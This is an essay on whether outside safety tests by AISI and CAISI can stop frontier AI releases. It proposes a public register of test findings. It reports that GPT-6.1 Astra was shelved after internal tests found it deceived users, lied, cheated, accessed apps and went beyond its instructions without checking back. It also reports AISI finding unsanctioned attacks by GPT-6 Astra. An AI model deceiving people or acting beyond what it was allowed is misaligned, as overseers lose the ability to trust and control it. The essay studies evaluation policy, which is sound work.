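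Tests often come too late to stop a release. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale on 28 September 2026, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its finding about the model's unsanctioned attacks. Ticong points out that AISI missed the period when Anthropic could still change Mythos 5.1's safeguards before launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

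OpenAI found these problems in internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). AISI's finding about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, concerned related behaviour. AISI's work may have influenced OpenAI's tests or standards, but nothing public shows that it did.

The decision shows that a test can stop a frontier release when the testers work for the company deciding whether to release. OpenAI had a strong reason to release the model, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. But the decision would have been harder for a company whose only new product had failed the same test. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. By early December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale.

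OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Delays that reporters don't hear about may well stay secret, including some that an outside test caused. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially for short delays to unannounced launches.

Even so, outside results may carry less weight than internal ones. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Developers had funded some of the outside evaluators. A company's promise to pause at a certain level of danger could give outside results more force, because the company would have to explain why it ignored a tester who found that level. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such promises, according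 to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so companies may dispute its assessment.

### Why a fix says little about a gate

A developer that learns of a fault can leave it, fix it or delay the release. Suppose leaving the fault would cost the developer *H* in lost customers, lawsuits and whatever value it puts on preventing harm. Fixing it costs *F* and delaying the release costs *D*. Roughly, the developer will fix the fault if *F* < *H*, and it will delay the release only if *D* < *H*.

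The cost of a repair, *F*, is usually far smaller than the cost of a delay, *D*. As an invented example, a repair might cost $50,000 in engineers' time, while a two-week delay might lose $50 million in sales. If the developer makes the repair, outsiders learn that it expected the fault to cost more than $50,000, but not whether it would have given up $50 million. Twenty such repairs would show that the developer takes reports seriously, but not that it would delay a launch.

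Repairs also happen when the tester and the developer want the same thing. OpenAI had no reason to keep a security hole in ChatGPT Agent once it knew about it. A gate matters when the two disagree, which is most likely if the developer can't repair the fault before the launch date. A developer may be able to close a hole in a filter in a day, but a tendency to deceive people comes from the model's training, and reducing it may take weeks of further training, which may not work. GPT-6.1 Astra had a problem of this second kind.

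A good reply to this argument is that if testers start early enough, the developer can fix everything important before launch, so an effective approval process will seldom have to block one. Aviation regulators rarely refuse to certify a new airliner, because manufacturers keep changing the design until it passes. AISI's work with OpenAI from May to August 2025 looks a little like this. But aircraft manufacturers make those changes knowing that the regulator can refuse certification. AISI and CAISI have no such power, so we can't tell from their record of fixes what a developer would do if it disagreed with them.

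### What would count as evidence

A public record of findings, developers' responses and dates would largely show whether the findings change what developers do. It could work like a drug trial register, with an entry for each fault once it is safe to publish. The table shows what an entry would contain and how much of that information is public for the best-documented case so far.

| Entry | CAISI's two faults in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 |
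|---|---|
| Who tested, and on what terms | CAISI, by agreement with OpenAI |
| Version tested | The released product; exact version not public |
| Date of the report | Not public; the joint work took place in July |
| Whether the developer already knew | OpenAI described the faults as new |
| Response | Fixed within one business day |
| Whether the tester checked the repair | Not public |
| Effect on the release or on access | None announced |

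None of the missing items would help an attacker now. The fourth row is particularly important because the outside test may have changed nothing if the developer's own staff had already found the fault. The sixth row matters because a repair can fail, or block one example of an attack but not others.

The record should accept reports from people who have no agreement with the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, distinguishes contracted evaluators from independent ones and argues that policy debates often overlook the second group. If companies answered contracted testers in a day and everybody else in three months, a common record would show the difference.

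To show that test results can stop a release, a developer would have to publish, before testing began, the result that would make it hold back a model, and name the outsider who would measure it. The most informative case would be one in which the developer's own tests cleared the model, the outsider's did not, and the developer delayed the release. Neither GPT-6.1 Astra nor the early Claude Opus 4 fits, because in both cases the developer's own tests had already found problems.

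AISI and OpenAI could start the record with the dozen or so reports from 2025. The faults are more than a year old, OpenAI has released several newer generations of models, and both presumably still have the dates.
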